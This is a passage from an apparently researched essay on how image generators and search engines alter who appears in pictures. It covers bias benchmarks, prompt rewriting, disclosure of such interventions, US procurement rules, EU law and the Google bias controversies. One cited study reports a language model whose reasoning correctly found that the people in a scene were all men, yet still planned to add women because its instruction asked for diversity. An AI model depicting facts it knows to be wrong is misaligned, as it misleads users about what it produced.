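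The table gives DALL·E 3's results for race. The last column converts the paper's measure of surplus diversity into a number of groups.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Extra racial groups per picture |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| Diversity instruction | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| The same, with step-by-step reasoning | 64.8% | 1.5 |
| The same, with facts a language model recalled | 66.1% | 1.5 |
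| The same, with facts from Wikipedia | 68.6% | 1.0 |

Wan and colleagues summarize the cost as an 11.03 per cent fall in accuracy and a 181.66 per cent rise in divergence from the historical level of diversity. The second figure makes the change sound larger than it is. It matches the average of four increases for DALL·E 3, which were 50 and 63 per cent for race and 309 and 305 per cent for gender. The gender increases are so large because gender diversity started only 5 percentage points above the historical level and rose to 21 points above it. One of the gender results is identical to Stable Diffusion's on every measure, which looks like a copying error, but the other, from a different instruction, shows nearly the same increase.

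The instructions made pictures more racially diverse in 54.7 per cent of cases. Among those cases, accuracy fell in 63.8 per cent (about 35 per cent of all cases) and held steady or improved in the rest.

The remedy is to look up the facts before making the picture. The system searches Wikipedia for the people who took part, a language model summarizes what it finds about their race and gender, and the summary goes into the prompt. This raised accuracy above DALL·E 3's level with no diversity instruction. Asking a language model to reason step by step worked less well. In some cases, its reasoning correctly identified the participants as all men but still included a plan for adding women, because the instruction called for diversity.

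This test favours the Wikipedia method, because the method uses the same search procedure and language model that produced the benchmark's answers. If GPT-4o misread a passage, it could make the same mistake in the answer key and in the prompt, and the benchmark would count the picture as correct. For gender, the method only roughly restored the original accuracy.

FairFace's errors also affect the scores. *Fact-or-Fair* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared its labels with human ones on 100 generated pictures and found that it got 1.87 per cent of genders and 19.63 per cent of races wrong. If it misread one face in five, about two-thirds of pictures of five white people would appear to include another race. Some of the extra groups counted in DALL·E 3's pictures may therefore be labelling errors. The differences between prompts are more reliable than the absolute scores, because the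 same errors affect every row.

Huang and colleagues also prove that accuracy limits variety. With two possible answers and accuracy *a*, the highest possible variety score is:

−*a* log₂ *a* − (1 − *a*) log₂(1 − *a*)

At 50 per cent accuracy the limit is 1, at 90 per cent it is 0.47 and at 100 per cent it is 0. A generator that always draws popes as men therefore can't vary their sex. But the proof covers only a single set of requests, so it doesn't rule out a generator that is accurate about popes and varied about CEOs, provided it can tell the two kinds of request apart.

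Language models are better equipped than image models to decide when a picture should not be diversified. On factual questions about gender, such as which sex has the higher life expectancy, GPT-4o chose the right answer 96 per cent of the time. DALL·E 3's portraits matched the right answer 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The comparison isn't quite fair, because GPT-4o chose from a list while DALL·E 3 had to draw someone to represent a statistic. GPT-4o's knowledge also has gaps, since it answered only 55 per cent of the questions about race correctly.

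### Scoring too much and too little variety

DoFaiR covers historical events, so it can't measure whether a generator that has become more accurate has also stopped varying the people it shows when asked for a CEO. *Beyond Overcorrection* (Friedrich, Welsch and colleagues, July 2025) tests both accuracy and variety with DivBench, a benchmark of 60 subjects. Twenty are open (such as "farmer"), 20 fix the person's gender ("nun") and 20 fix the race ("samurai"). The researchers generated 100 pictures of each subject with every model and used LLaVA, a vision-language model, to label the people in them.

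Precision is the share of the labels found in the pictures that are correct for the subject, so it falls when a generator over-diversifies. Recall is the share of the correct labels that appear in the pictures, so it falls when a generator under-diversifies. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

| Subject | Correct labels | Labels found | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
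| CEO | Male, female | Male | 1/1 = 1 | 1/2 = 0.5 | 0.67 |
| Pope | Male | Male, female | 1/2 = 0.5 | 1/1 = 1 | 0.67 |

F1 treats the two failures as equally bad. A publisher of history textbooks would probably care more about precision, and a stock-photo company more about recall, so they should look at the two scores separately.

Nearly all of the models, including DALL·E 3, Imagen 3 and several versions of Stable Diffusion, had high precision and much lower recall. The exception was Firefly, Adobe's commercial generator, which had the highest recall and F1 but also over-diversified more than the others.

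The researchers then tried three ways to diversify Stable Diffusion 3.5. The first steered every picture towards a random gender and race, whatever the prompt. For the other two, they had the language model Llama 3 complete a sentence about the likely gender and descent of a face, such as a pope's. They repeated this several times and took the majority answer. One of these methods then steered only the traits that Llama 3 had left open, and the other wrote suitable traits into the prompt.

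Rewriting the prompt in this way scored best on precision, recall and F1. Random steering had lower precision because it changed fixed traits too. Friedrich and colleagues observed that generators do better when the prompt states a trait explicitly, as "firewoman" states gender. "Pope" only implies gender, so a rewriter that changes it to "a male pope" makes the trait explicit.

Sixty subjects are too few to compare models precisely. If a generator got 5 of the 20 gendered subjects wrong, its true error rate on similar subjects could be anywhere from about 11 to 47 per cent. Making 100 pictures of each subject doesn't narrow that range, because the uncertainty comes from the choice of subjects.

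Some of the answers are also disputable. The list of subjects with a fixed race includes "olympic medal winner", although people of many races have won medals, and "viking", which is less clear-cut than it looks. It also includes "sheikha", but none of the four racial labels LLaVA could choose from (African, East Asian, Indian and Western) obviously fits one.

The scores may also be sensitive to single pictures. The published formulas count labels and set no minimum number of pictures, so one woman among 100 CEOs would be enough for full recall, and one man mislabelled as a woman among 100 popes would halve the precision. If LLaVA mislabelled 1 per cent of pictures in this way, it would do so at least once for about 63 per cent of such subjects. Friedrich and colleagues warn that LLaVA makes errors but don't report how many. The high precision of most models suggests that LLaVA rarely mislabelled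 gender in this way.

The finding that most generators under-diversify is more secure, because larger audits with different methods, such as Balestri's, are consistent with it. His prompts don't specify any traits, so they can't show whether the two generators he tested also over-diversify. The case for context-aware rewriting is plausible and fits the DoFaiR results, but DivBench tested it on only one generator.

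A newer test measures a simpler kind of overreach, adding people to pictures that shouldn't contain any, as DALL·E 3's rewriter once did to a scene of potato kings. *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) describes a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 trained to vary people's race. On 80 prompts for things such as landscapes and food, 1.6 per cent of its pictures included a person, compared with 2.2 per cent for the original model. The training therefore didn't make the model insert people, but these prompts don't test how it would depict a pope.

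### Mixed groups, fiction and alternative histories

Many historical groups were neither uniform nor as varied as the modern world. The Washington Post pointed out that Viking trade routes reached Turkey and North Africa, and that archaeologists have evidence of Black people in Viking-era Britain. So a picture of a Black Viking is not necessarily wrong, but a set of pictures in which most Vikings are Black would be misleading. For such groups, a developer needs a target distribution based on the historical record, rather than a simple choice between "open" and "fixed". The same applies to some present-day places. For example, Baum and Villasenor say that street scenes in Reykjavik and Tokyo should reflect the people who typically live there.

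Good records for such a target often don't exist. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić (2025), in *Synthetic History*, generated 30,000 pictures from prompts that name no country, such as "A person listening to music in the 18th century". They had GPT-4o estimate a plausible mix of people for each activity and period. They checked its estimates against statistics where they could, for education, farming and work since the 19th century, and found an average error of 4.64 percentage points. The error for earlier periods and other activities is unknown, and they don't treat the estimates as historical fact.

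Their results also suggest that turning diversification off doesn't make historical pictures accurate. The three generators they tested had no added diversity instruction. One of them, FLUX.1, showed mostly women in scenes of learning from the 17th and 18th centuries, although GPT-4o estimated that most learners then were men. It also showed too many men cooking. The generators had trouble with objects too, and the researchers' automatic check flagged a quarter of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures of the 1930s for anachronisms. The researchers suspect that the models often respond more to the activity than to the period.

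A picture of a particular fictional character should follow the book's description unless the user changes it, but a request for "a wizard" leaves most traits open. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (2025) gives an example from casting, in which Gemini recommended the British actor Benedict Cumberbatch to play the last emperor of China. A director might choose him, but a system that suggests him unprompted has ignored a relevant fact about the role. The paper proposes testing whether models can treat groups differently, and whether they do so only when they should.

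Some users ask for alternative histories, which deliberately contradict the facts. Someone who requests "the Founding Fathers as Black women" has already specified race and gender. A system that looks up the facts, as Wan and colleagues propose, could wrongly correct the request, so it should check only traits that the user hasn't mentioned. "An alternative history in which Rome never fell" is harder to handle because the user hasn't specified who should appear. The system could reasonably start with the historical population and let the user revise it, or ask first who should appear.

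Whether to diversify a picture sometimes depends on facts about the user. The Next Web's *Google makes Gemini's personalized image generation free for all US users* describes a feature that draws on a person's Gmail, Google Photos and other Google data. If someone asks it for a picture of their family at the beach, their photos show traits that the prompt doesn't specify, and a diversity rule based only on the prompt would miss them.

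Developers can also leave more of the decision to users. *T-DIG* (2026) describes a system in which users name what should vary across a set of pictures, such as ethnicity or gender. A user can ask for variety in pictures of CEOs but not in pictures of popes. The paper acknowledges that the same control can produce stereotyped pictures. The system also still needs a default for people who don't specify anything.

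## Telling users, buyers and regulators what was changed

People can only override a default if they know it exists. In *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) sent DALL·E 3 the prompt "a family". The system revised it to describe a picnic with an East Asian mother, a white father, a Black teenage girl, a South Asian boy and a Middle Eastern toddler. Someone who saw only the picture couldn't tell whether the revised prompt had specified those people or the image model had generated them without such an instruction.

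How much detail people need depends on what they do with the system. A user mainly needs to know that the system filled in these traits and that specifying different ones will change them. An agency that buys the system for thousands of employees also needs to know when and how often it does this. A regulator may need to see the instruction itself.

### What a full disclosure would contain

A full disclosure of a value intervention has six parts. The answers below are for an imaginary generator that uses the CEO figures from the earlier insertion example.

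1. **Existence.** The company changes who appears in some pictures.
2. **Location.** A language model rewrites the prompt, and the image model is unchanged.
3. **Target.** Half of the people shown should be women, whatever the job.
4. **Trigger.** The rewriter acts when a prompt describes a person without giving a gender, unless historical facts settle it. It catches about 80 per cent of such prompts.
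5. **Measured effect.** Women appear in 5 per cent of CEO pictures with the rewriter off and 41 per cent with it on, in tests of 1,000 pictures each.
6. **Changes over time.** In March, the company raised the share of prompts it catches from 50 to 80 per cent, which raised women's share from 27.5 to 41 per cent.

This disclosure takes about 100 words and reveals no code. Leaving out any part would make the rest much less useful. If the company published only the target, readers might think that half of the CEOs the system draws are women, when the actual figure is 41 per cent. If it published only the effect on CEOs, a history teacher wouldn't know whether the system also draws female popes. And if the company never updates the disclosure, it becomes misleading after the next release.

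### How the main cases score

The table grades one main account of each system, usually the company's own. "Yes" means the account is specific enough for an outsider to check, and "partly" means it is vague or incomplete, or came out only after users noticed something.

| System | Account graded | Exists | Where | Target | Trigger | Effect | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Images | 2022 announcement | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
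| Pinterest | 2023 engineering paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| LinkedIn | 2019 engineering paper | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DALL·E 2 | 2022 announcement and spokesperson | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | No |
| DALL·E 3 | 2023 system card | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Gemini | Raghavan's 2024 explanation | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | Partly |
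| ChatGPT Images 2.5 | 2026 system card | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | 2026 model card | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Pinterest and LinkedIn do best because their engineers wrote research papers, and reviewers expect a paper to define its method and report results. Pinterest loses a point for publishing percentage increases without the starting levels. LinkedIn gave the levels before and after the change, but its paper covers only one version of the system.

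The DALL·E 3 card comes closest among the generators. In it, OpenAI describes the rewriting, says it applies to "ungrounded" prompts, and shows pictures for "a portrait of a veterinarian" from before and after it tuned its instructions. But the card doesn't specify what mix of people the company wanted. It also doesn't define the "idealized behavior" that its scores measure, so outsiders can't tell what a score of 64 means. DALL·E 2's "12 times" figure, which measures users' impressions, is no easier to check.

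A row of "no" means only that a reader can't tell from the card whether the system has an intervention. OpenAI disclosed more in March 2025. The demographic figures in its GPT-4o card would have rated a "partly" for effect, because they covered the finished output but included no comparison with the same system without any intervention.

### Who can read revised prompts

A company can also disclose an intervention for each picture by showing the revised prompt. Urman and colleagues report that commercial systems show revised prompts to developers through their programming interfaces but not on their websites, and that users typically can't turn revision off. Most people who look at the pictures therefore can't read what was added.

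Access to the revised prompts lets researchers find where a bias comes from. Urman and colleagues wrote 280 everyday prompts, such as "a living room", and repeated them for 31 combinations of language and place. They collected the revised prompts from DALL·E 3, Google's Imagen 4 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5. The revisions added snow and birch trees to many scenes in Finland, whatever the subject, and DALL·E 3 put a koala beside an Australian opposition politician.

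They then gave the original and revised prompts for four English-speaking countries to two open image models that have no rewriter. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures only with the revised prompts, as did pubs and cobblestones for Britain. India was a partial exception, because the image models drew bindis and dhotis even from the original prompts. The researchers couldn't have separated the rewriter's share of the stereotyping from the image model's if they'd had only the finished pictures.

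Revised prompts would also let readers distinguish between random-insertion rules that produce the same mix of pictures. A reader of 400 revised prompts could count how many mention a gender and how many of those say "woman". The margin of error on the first count would be about 4 percentage points, small enough to distinguish a system that changes 80 per cent of prompts from one that changes 90 per cent.

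Companies can withdraw access to revised prompts. Urman and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system in their audit, but in about March 2026, before they had collected any data from it, xAI began returning an empty field instead of the revised prompt. As a result, all three systems in the audit come from OpenAI and Google.

The revised prompts in the API may also differ from those in the consumer product. OpenAI's DALL·E 3 card states that the two sometimes had different safeguards and could give different results. The gap is wider for GPT-Image-1.5 because API callers can choose which language model rewrites the prompt. Urman and colleagues chose gpt-5.4-nano, partly to save money, so their findings for that system may not describe what ChatGPT users got.

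A refused request leaves no revised prompt, so the record has the most gaps for some of the most sensitive requests. DALL·E 3 refused 72 per cent of the political prompts about China that Urman and colleagues wrote in simplified Chinese, but under 17 per cent of those for English-speaking countries.

A revised prompt can't show changes made outside the text, such as fine-tuning the image model or steering it during generation. Showing revised prompts in consumer apps would still be an easy improvement, since the companies already produce them and send them to developers.

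### The executive order of July 2025

US federal rules have made disclosure a condition of selling AI to the government. They began with Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). The order criticises "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs", and its first example is an image system that changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings.

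The order's binding part, however, covers only large language models, which it defines as models that generate natural-language responses. An image generator that works alone falls outside that definition. ChatGPT's image feature is harder to classify because a language model revises the prompt, and the order doesn't address this case.

Agencies may buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Under the first, truth-seeking, a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. Under the second, ideological neutrality, a model must not "manipulate responses in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion), and developers must not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user".

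That exception makes the rule partly about disclosure rather than content. The order told the budget office to let vendors comply by being open about such judgments, for instance by disclosing the system prompt, specifications or evaluations. If the exception applied to prompt insertion, making the revised prompt visible would help a vendor comply. A vendor that breaks its contract and doesn't fix the problem may have to pay for the system's removal.

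### The budget office's memo

The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), known as M-26-04, followed on 11 December. It sets two levels of disclosure. At the minimum level, agencies must ask for an acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card; guidance for users; and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles.

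An agency that needs more information can ask for an enhanced level of disclosure. This can include system prompts, the kinds of output that filters block, and the methods and results of the vendor's bias tests. It can also include changes made to comply with another government's rules and controls a reseller has added to somebody else's model.

The minimum level wouldn't reveal much about who appears in pictures. A vendor could meet the requirement for a card with the ChatGPT Images 2.5 card, which scores "no" on all six parts of the checklist. The enhanced level could reveal an instruction to diversify and any test of its effect, but only if the agency knows to ask. For image generators, the memo says only that agencies should use the guidance "where practicable".

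Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* notes that the memo bans no particular model and mainly requires information. Hickok (2026) criticises it for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The memo's text supports both criticisms. The bias tests it mentions are the vendor's own, and agencies need to amend existing contracts only "to the extent practicable", at the latest before extending them.

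Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their procurement policies. The Department of Energy (2026) made the requirements mandatory across the department in a May letter to its contracting officers. The memo expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs contracts that many federal agencies buy through, so its standard terms apply to many vendors. It published two drafts of an AI clause in 2026 before finalizing it.

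The first draft, the General Services Administration's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March. According to Jenner & Block, it required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure that their systems followed the principles. The June draft dropped that qualifier and required them to ensure compliance. It also removed the reference to DEI, but Venable (2026) quotes its ban on embedding ideological judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or other settings. A hidden instruction to diversify pictures could easily have led to a dispute under that wording.

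Companies objected to the GSA's AI clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports more than 75 comments on it. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement said that contractors who resell or integrate other companies' models can't guarantee that those models are neutral.

The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, found that it dropped the ban on embedding judgments and most of the "unbiased AI principles" wording. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make a model answer factual questions accurately and objectively, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. The government can run automated tests for bias, truthfulness, safety and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of the model at any time.

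Some of the wording remains. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that contractors must still provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the principles. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, responded to the cuts with the "Hallelujah" of the title. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but objected that people could understand "ideological content" very differently.

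The most useful new duty for the checklist is to report changes. A contractor must tell the government within seven calendar days about a material change that materially increases bias, weakens safeguards, or makes answers less accurate or truthful. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), the notice must describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and any negative effects found. The seven days start when the contractor identifies the change, so the government may learn of it only after people have been using the altered system for some time.

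Whether a change "increases bias" can depend on the baseline. Suppose an update raises women's share of CEO pictures from 5 to 41 per cent. The gap shrinks from 28 points to 8 if the baseline is US chief executives, 33 per cent of whom are women, so the vendor has no increase to report. The gap grows from about 5 points to 31 if the baseline is Fortune 500 chief executives, 10.4 per cent of whom are women. Unless a contract names the baseline, a vendor can choose one that lets it avoid giving notice.

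Zava describes two other terms that could matter for pictures. The government can test the system as its own users have it, which avoids relying on a developer interface that behaves differently. If a system acts in several steps and records them, the contractor must also provide a summary of those steps. A revised prompt could plausibly count as a recorded step, although nobody seems to have tested that reading.

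The clause applies to language models and to products that include one as a material feature, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. It therefore probably covers a chatbot that makes pictures but not a standalone image generator. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

### The Pentagon's guidance

The Pentagon issued its own guidance on 20 October, one day after the GSA clause took effect. The guidance calls compliance with the order and the budget office's memo mandatory (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). It includes three templates for officials: one for choosing how much disclosure a purchase needs, one for telling bidders which documents to submit, and one for writing the requirements into the contract.

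The Pentagon kept the "Unbiased AI Principles" language that the GSA had mostly removed. Its departments can adapt the templates to each purchase, so a company that sells the same chatbot to several of them may have to disclose its system prompt to one and only a system card to another.

### Search engines and models under EU law

US rules apply to what the government buys from a company. EU law applies to services offered to the public and sets different requirements for search engines and for the makers of AI models.

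The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 places its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission put Google Search, Pinterest and LinkedIn in this group in 2023. The Act requires each of them to assess every year whether its service, including its algorithms, could harm fundamental rights such as the right to non-discrimination. Each must also act on the risks it finds, pay for an independent audit and publish reports on all of this, with confidential parts removed.

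A separate EU regulation from 2019 required search engines to publish the main factors that determine their rankings and how much each matters. The Commission proposed repealing it in November 2025. Even fully in force, it would probably not have revealed a skin-tone adjustment. Gleason and colleagues' data suggest that only about 3 per cent of image searches leave open who should appear, and a factor that affects so few searches is unlikely to count as a main one.

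The AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can include large text-to-image models under the Commission's guidelines. The makers of these models must keep technical documentation of key design choices, what the model is designed to optimise for, and methods used to detect biases in the training data. Regulators can ask for this documentation, and the public gets a summary of the training content.

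| Who learns | Large search engines | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| The public | Reports on risks, remedies and audits | A summary of training content |
| Regulators | How the algorithms work and were tested | Technical documentation on request |
| Outside researchers | Internal data, if a regulator approves the project | No equivalent right |

Outsiders have a legal route to internal data if they want to study Google Images, but have to rely on the public interface to study an image generator. This is odd, because a search ranking at least shows its results and links to their sources, while a prompt rewriter can change a prompt without leaving a trace.

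The AI Act's duties also apply mainly to the model. If the company that runs the chat product adds an instruction to vary the people in pictures, the image model's documentation need not mention it. The makers of the most capable models must assess further risks, but discrimination isn't among the four singled out in the EU's code of practice, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The Act requires makers of image generators to mark their pictures as artificial in a way that software can detect, but the mark doesn't show whether anyone altered the prompt.

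### The case for secrecy

Search companies have a good reason to keep some ranking rules private, because people game them. A website owner who knows exactly what earns a high position can supply it without making the site any more useful to searchers. For this reason, the 2019 EU regulation let search engines withhold details that would allow people to manipulate results and harm consumers.

The risk that publishing a rule will help people game it depends on what they could gain. LinkedIn ranks job candidates and infers their gender, so a candidate could in principle benefit from misleading the system, but LinkedIn still published its rule. Pinterest uses a computer vision model to assign skin-tone ranges, so a seller can't gain by typing a false label. The seller could photograph the same dress on people with different skin tones, but that would give Pinterest the varied pictures it says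 it needs.

The argument that disclosure helps people game the system is much weaker for image generators, because nobody competes for a place in a generated picture. A user who learns that the system adds a gender to vague prompts can only respond by naming the gender they want, which the system ought to allow. Safety filters are different because a published list of blocked words would show people how to get around them, but a company can keep that list private and still disclose its demographic target for pictures of CEOs.

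Urman and colleagues acknowledge a related risk with their own data, which others could use to reverse-engineer the rewriters or to write prompts designed to produce stereotypes. They withheld the pictures but released the revised prompts, arguing that the rewriters were already adding stereotypes to millions of pictures without public scrutiny.

Trade secrets are the other main reason. Baker Botts warned that the GSA's first draft would have made contractors reveal training methods within 30 days of winning a contract. The June draft added an exception for trade secrets, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The executive order and the budget office's memo also tell agencies to avoid, where practicable, demanding model weights (the numbers a model learns in training).

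These protections seem reasonable, but they cover very little of the checklist. A competitor can't rebuild an image generator just from knowing that half of the CEOs in its images should be women. Pinterest and LinkedIn disclosed far more, including their formulas. Protecting secrets is also a poor reason to hide revised prompts from ordinary users, since any developer with an account can collect them.

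Companies could object that a rival might collect thousands of original and revised prompts to train its own rewriter. That would be a better reason to limit bulk access than to hide the revised prompts from someone who makes a few pictures a week. It also wouldn't justify refusing access to a regulator or a vetted researcher, who can be bound to confidentiality.

Resellers can't disclose what the developer won't tell them. The budget office's memo deals with this fairly well by letting agencies ask a reseller about the controls it has added itself. The developer's own instructions may still be hidden, and then the agency has to decide whether to buy without seeing them.

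The US rules may also have given companies a new reason to disclose little. The executive order can excuse an ideological judgment if the vendor is open about it, but it still forbids manipulating responses in favour of DEI. A published target of equal shares could therefore help a vendor defend itself or be used as evidence against the vendor. OpenAI released its demographic figures for GPT-4o four months before the order, and its 2026 cards contain none. The company may have become more cautious, but the timing fits equally well with a shift of attention towards biological and cyber risks. Federal contracts could reduce the legal uncertainty by stating that disclosing a target is not in itself a violation.

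## Disputes over whether these interventions are manipulation

When a company changes who appears in its pictures without telling anyone, critics can object to the new mix of people and also accuse the company of manipulating its users. American politicians made this accusation against Google Search from 2018, and Gemini's critics made a similar one in 2024. Other critics think such changes do too little.

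The manipulation argument needs three premises:

1. The system has an unmodified output.
2. The developer departs from that output to serve its own values.
3. Users don't know about the departure, so it misleads them.

If all three are true, the developer is shaping what people believe without their knowledge, which is roughly what "manipulation" means.

### Whether an unmodified output exists

Karan Bhatia told a Senate subcommittee on Google's behalf that the company had made more than 3,200 improvements to Search in 2018 (*Testimony of Karan Bhatia*, 2019). Every version of Search before and after those changes depended on engineers' decisions about what counts as relevant, so none of them was the natural order of the web. It is just as unclear what an unmodified output would be for a generator. For example, OpenAI filtered DALL·E 2's training images and then reweighted them, and someone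 who objects to the reweighting has to explain why the filtered collection counts as unmodified.

Defenders of these interventions often reply that no ranking or training set is neutral. They are right, but the first premise still holds in a weaker form, which only requires knowing what the system would have shown without a particular change. Companies can often find that out. Pinterest and LinkedIn both did so by giving the new ranking to some users and the old one to others.

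Google made its position harder to defend by presenting its results as neutral. Bhatia testified that Google's products "reflect the online world that is out there", and that description makes any deliberate change to the results look like tampering.

### Whose values the change serves

Some interventions serve users' wishes as well as the developer's values. Pinterest chose fashion and beauty for its intervention partly because people had been adding skin tones to their searches. Gemini's design seems to have been based more on the developer's values. Morris reported that Jack Krawczyk, Gemini's product lead, defended it by citing Google's AI principles and its aim to "reflect our global user base". Some users may have wanted that, but Google made the decision for all of them.

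At a Senate hearing in June 2019, the computer scientist Stephen Wolfram asked who decides that a recommendation is wrong, and by what definition. He said he wouldn't want to be a moral arbiter for the world (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 116-572*). But a company that leaves a skewed page alone has also decided what is acceptable. A change therefore isn't manipulative just because a developer acted on its values, and the argument depends mostly on whether the change was kept secret.

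### What a hidden change misleads people about

Whether a hidden change to image results misleads people depends on what they take the pictures to show. In 2015, women made up 11 per cent of the people pictured in Google's results for "CEO" and 27 per cent of US chief executives. If Google had quietly raised the first figure to 27 per cent, the results would have been more accurate for people learning who runs companies, but less accurate for people learning how the web portrays CEOs. Raising it to 50 per cent would have misled both groups.

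A generated portrait isn't a report about real CEOs, so users are more likely to be mistaken about where its details came from. A user may think the image model produced a woman in response to the word "CEO", when a prompt rewriter had added "woman".

A critic can accept that every system has a skew and still object to hidden changes. If Google's page shows too few women because of the photographs and captions on the web, it may be that nobody at Google chose that result. A deliberate change is different because someone at the company knows about it, could reverse it and could have told users. This distinction seems right, but it weakens once the company learns about the skew. Google has had published evidence of the CEO gap since 2015, so leaving it in place is now also a choice.

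This objection is to secrecy, so disclosure largely answers it. People can still reasonably object to a fully disclosed target, but they are then disputing the target, not alleging manipulation.

Senator John Thune suggested giving users a switch between filtered and unfiltered results. Wolfram doubted it would work, because companies would have a motive to give bad results to people who withheld their data, and users would soon face a confusing number of switches. He preferred to let outside companies do the final ranking, so that people could choose one they trusted, as they choose a newspaper. In *Responses to Written Questions Submitted by Honorable John Thune to Maggie Stanphill*, Stanphill replied for Google that people could already choose other search engines.

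Thune was mainly concerned with personalised results, but a switch might suit image generators better, because a company could let users turn off only the added descriptions of people. Doing so would bring back the image model's own defaults, which aren't neutral.

### Claims of rigged search results

On 28 August 2018, President Trump tweeted that Google had "RIGGED" its results for "Trump News" and that 96 per cent of them came from left-wing media. PBS (2018) noted that he offered no evidence for the figure. Jacobson (2018) rated it false in *No, 96% of Google news stories on Trump aren't from left-wing outlets*. Google denied biasing its results toward any political ideology.

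Many Americans already distrusted technology companies. AFP's *Trump says Google is 'rigged' with bad news about him* (2018) cites a Pew survey from that June in which 72 per cent of respondents accepted the idea that social media platforms actively censor opposing political views. The survey measured beliefs about social media, so it isn't evidence about what Google Search did.

In December, the House Judiciary Committee questioned Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. *Lawmakers Grill Google CEO Sundar Pichai. But He Emerges Merely Singed* (Abril, 2018) reports that Pichai said no employee or group of employees could influence search results. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, told Republicans who disliked their results to "consider blaming yourself".

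The best test of the political charge came from The Economist. As Bhatia described it to the Senate in July 2019, the magazine built a model that predicted each news site's share of Google's results from its output, reach and accuracy, then searched for 31 terms on every day of 2018 and collected 175,000 links. The actual shares matched the predictions, with no sign of political favouritism. But the test treats accuracy as a legitimate reason to rank a site higher, so it won't convince someone who thinks the accuracy ratings are themselves biased. Google's own evidence was weaker. It included view counts for Republican and Democratic senators' YouTube channels, which depend heavily on the senators' popularity.

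Google also made denials that were too broad to defend easily. Bhatia told the Senate subcommittee that "we don't use blacklists, whitelists to influence our search results". That November, the Wall Street Journal reported that Google kept blacklists that removed some sites or stopped them from appearing in certain kinds of results, and that changing one took at least two people. *Referral of Karan Bhatia for Potential False Statements Violations* (2019), from the advocacy group Campaign for Accountability, asked the subcommittee to refer him to the Department of Justice. The reported blacklists don't contradict Bhatia's narrower statement that Google didn't use such lists "to favor political outcomes", but they are hard to reconcile with Pichai's claim that no group of employees could influence results.

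An independent audit could have helped settle the dispute. The Washington Times (2019) reported that Bhatia repeatedly refused to commit to one, saying he wasn't sure a single audit of all of Google's policies would be viable.

### The leaked fairness documents

In June 2019, Project Veritas, a conservative group that makes undercover recordings, released what it said were internal Google documents. One document, quoted in TheBlaze's *Google exec discusses 'preventing the next Trump situation'* (2019), described showing mostly men in a search for CEOs as "algorithmic unfairness", even if the results were factually accurate, because they would reinforce a stereotype about women in leadership.

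The passage allows for taking no action when results match current reality, and for acting in other cases to "help society reach a more fair and equitable state", so it doesn't say that Google should always change such a page. If genuine, it is good evidence that people at Google had considered changing accurate results because of their values, but it isn't evidence that Google had done so.

The day after the release, Senator Ted Cruz read out a leaked slide that said "I propose we make machine learning intentionally human-centered and intervene for fairness". He asked Maggie Stanphill, a Google director who worked on digital well-being, whether she agreed with it. She didn't know the document but said she disagreed. The words "I propose" suggest one employee's idea, but Cruz called it a policy in his later written questions.

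Those written questions were otherwise good. Cruz asked who at Google decides when to give up accuracy for fairness, what criteria they use, and whether Google would tell users when it had changed their results for this reason. In *Questions for the Record for Karan Bhatia*, Bhatia replied that Google tests its changes thoroughly and doesn't manipulate results to promote a political ideology. He didn't say who decides or whether Google would tell users, and he neither confirmed nor disputed the document. His reply didn't address the main issue, because a company can change the share of women on a page of CEO results without favouring any party.

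In another answer, Bhatia wrote that "social value" and "social desirability" were not factors in Google's search algorithms. By May 2022, Google was showing a wider range of skin tones in broad searches about people, a change that is hard to describe without some idea of social value. However, Google announced the change, so it wasn't hidden.

The leak should also be read with caution. The Daily Beast reported that Jen Gennai, the Google executive in the accompanying video, said Project Veritas had filmed her without her consent and "selectively edited" her words. Big If True's *Project Veritas posts questionable document following its Google bias allegations* (2019) found that another supposed Google document, which the group posted later that week, appeared to be fabricated.

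Senator Brian Schatz, a Democrat, saw the hearing as a political tactic. He accused some members of Congress of "working the refs" by alleging bias to make technology companies afraid to remove extreme or false material. Thune replied that both sides did this.

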